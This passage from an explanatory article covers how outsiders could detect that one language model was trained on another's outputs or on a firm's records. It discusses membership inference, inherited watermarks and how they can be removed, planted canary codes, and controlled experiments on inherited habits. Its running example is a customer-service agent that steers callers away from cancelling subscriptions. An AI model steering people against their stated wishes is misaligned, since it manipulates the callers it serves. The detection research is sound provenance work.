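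Cursor also offered Claude directly to its customers, and this shorter route could have a larger effect. If 30% of the recorded sessions had run on Claude, the same habit would rise by 2.4 points in Grok without passing through Moonshot. Someone who found one of Claude's habits in Grok 4.5 would therefore have no reason to assume that it came through Kimi. Composer 2.5 has another possible source, because Cursor trained it on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2 and hasn't disclosed which model wrote them.

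The links also differ in which traits they can pass on. Cursor started from Kimi's weights, so Composer could have inherited even traits that leave no visible sign in text. Moonshot and SpaceXAI would have had only text to learn from, and training on text rarely passes such traits between different base models.

Other companies may in turn have distilled Grok. According to MeriTalk, a US government advisory of September 2026 lists Grok, Claude, GPT and Gemini among the models that six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, have distilled.

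### Guessing whether a model has seen a text

Outsiders can't inspect most training sets, but they can look for traces of the data in the finished model. Membership inference means trying to tell whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Training on a text makes the model assign its tokens higher probability, so the simplest test measures how well the model predicts the text. If the model predicts one of Larkline's transcripts much better than transcripts of similar calls it can't have been trained on, that transcript may have been in the data.

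This is difficult with large models because they usually train on a text only once or a few times, among trillions of other tokens, so each text leaves a very faint trace. Many calls also resemble one another, so a model that has seen hundreds of similar transcripts can predict an unseen one well. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) reports that several methods, tested on models with up to 12 billion parameters, did little better than guessing in most cases.

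Some earlier tests appeared to work because researchers had compared older texts from the training data with texts written after training ended, and the tests could tell the two groups apart by date. Larkline would make the same mistake if it compared last year's calls with this year's and had changed its prices in between.

A weak test also produces many false alarms. Suppose a test flags 20% of the texts a model trained on and 10% of those it didn't. If Larkline checks 10,000 texts and one in 100 was in the training data, the test correctly flags 20 and wrongly flags 990. Combining the results for many texts can help, but only if Larkline has held back a comparable set of calls that no developer could have obtained.

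These tests work best on models whose weights are public, such as Kimi but not Claude or Composer, because the tester can read the exact probability of every token. Using the weights also ensures that the tester is examining the right model. If Moonshot did pass customers' requests to Claude, a researcher who tested Kimi through Moonshot's service might have been examining Claude, and 林 warns that one must know which model actually produced the answers. A model calling itself Claude doesn't prove that its developer trained it by querying Claude, since the developer could have collected Claude's answers from the web, where there are plenty.

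### Watermarks that a student inherits

A developer can watermark its model's outputs in advance to make copies easier to recognise. In a common type of watermark, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine which half of the vocabulary counts as "green" for each new token. The model slightly favours green tokens. Readers don't notice this, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens, which make up about 50% of ordinary text and a larger share of watermarked text.

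Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that a student trained on watermarked text can pick up the watermark's preference for green tokens. With access to the student's weights, they detected this preference even when only 5% of the fine-tuning text was watermarked. If none of the text had been watermarked, the chance of a signal this strong would have been below one in 100,000.

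The student's preference can be very weak, so the tester needs a lot of text. If 51% of a student's tokens are green, a sample of 1,000 tokens has 510 green ones instead of the expected 500, and a count at least that high occurs by luck more than a quarter of the time. A sample of 100,000 tokens has 51,000 instead of 50,000, which has less than a one in a billion chance of occurring by luck. This calculation treats the tokens as independent, so the tester must not count the same phrase repeatedly.

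In a later study, *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025), Sander and colleagues applied the idea to pretraining. They had a model reword test questions with a watermark, then trained billion-parameter models on data that included the reworded questions. They could detect the leak when it was large enough to raise the models' scores noticeably. Cursor could watermark CursorBench in a similar way to check whether a new Grok had trained on its tasks.

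Watermarks give less protection against a copier who expects them. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan et al., 2025) found that a developer can remove the watermark a student model inherits from its teacher while keeping most of what the student learned. Finding no watermark in a model is therefore only weak evidence that its developer didn't train it on another model's outputs.

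A watermark also identifies the model that wrote a text, not the firm that used the model. If Claude's outputs had one, Larkline's calls and the clinic's bookings would carry the same signal. Larkline can't easily add its own, because Anthropic's software chooses the tokens. In the chain above, finding Claude's watermark in Grok wouldn't show whether it came through Kimi or directly from sessions in which Cursor's customers used Claude. A separate watermark in Composer's outputs would help distinguish the two routes.

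### Planting one string out of a thousand

A firm that doesn't control its model's outputs can still mark its records. Suppose Larkline creates 1,000 random reference codes of the same length and format. It picks one at random, adds it to several hundred transcripts, and keeps the other 999 secret. When a new model comes out, Larkline ranks all 1,000 codes by the probability the model assigns to each.

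If the developer never had the transcripts, the planted code is equally likely to land at any of the 1,000 ranks, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first and a 1 in 100 chance of landing in the top ten. Larkline can calculate these odds without knowing anything about the rest of the training data, because it chose the code at random. Zhang and colleagues (2024) favour tests of this kind in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. They argue that with ordinary membership inference, no one can establish how often an innocent developer would be accused.

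The figure of 1 in 1,000 is the chance of the result if the developer did not use the data, not the chance that the developer is innocent. If Larkline initially put the chance of use at 1%, and the test always detects use, a first place should raise its estimate to about 91%. If Larkline checks 20 unrelated models, none of which used its data, the chance that the code comes first in at least one of them is about 2%. A second code, drawn independently, would help, because both would come first by luck only once in a million tests.

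A code usually has to be repeated in the training data before a test can detect that a model was trained on it. In *Proving Membership in LLM Pretraining Data via Data Watermarks* (2024), Johnny Wei, Ryan Wang and Robin Jia studied random-looking codes that already occurred in the training data of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. They could reliably detect those that occurred at least 90 times. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), Meeus and colleagues planted invented sentences in the training data of a much smaller model. Existing methods missed medium-length sentences even after 100 repetitions, though longer ones became detectable with more repetitions.

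The planted code can also disappear while the rest of a record goes into training. Developers remove duplicated passages and text that looks like personal data, and a reference code may count as either. If the developer has another model rewrite the calls, the new version may keep the steering but drop the code. So a code from Larkline would be unlikely to survive even the first step of a chain like the one from Claude to Grok, and each company along the way would have to plant a new one.

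### From use of the data to inherited behaviour

If the planted code does come first, the developer almost certainly trained on some of Larkline's records, but the new model may still cancel subscriptions at the first request. If it does steer callers, it may have learned to do so in an RL environment, with no influence from Larkline's records.

To show inheritance, the developer would need a comparison like the one suggested for Grok 4.5, between two versions of the model that differ only in Larkline's part of the data. The first would be trained on the original calls. The second would be trained on the same callers' requests, but with replies from a model that cancels promptly, so that both versions are trained equally on handling cancellations.

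The developer would then test both versions, without Larkline's instructions, on new cancellation requests to other businesses, such as the clinic. It should test them before and after post-training to see whether the habit lasts. If the first version consistently steers more callers across several training runs with different random settings, Larkline's replies caused the difference.

Detecting a small effect requires many test conversations. In the worked example with three firms, the share of replies that offered another task rose from 5% to 6.4%. A difference of that size could easily be due to chance with 1,000 replies from each version, but with 10,000 it would be more than four times the standard error, which doesn't include variation between training runs.

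Only the developer can run this experiment on a real model, but a firm could get closer to an answer by planting a behaviour instead of a code. Larkline could list 100 harmless habits, such as confirming the date before the name, pick one at random and have its agent follow it for a year. It would then test the next model for all 100 habits, with Larkline's instructions removed, and rank them by how much each had increased since the previous model. If Larkline's calls had no influence, the chosen habit would have a 1 in 100 chance of ranking first. A habit that appears in every call might pass on more easily than steering does, so Larkline should choose habits that its agent would show only in cancellation calls.
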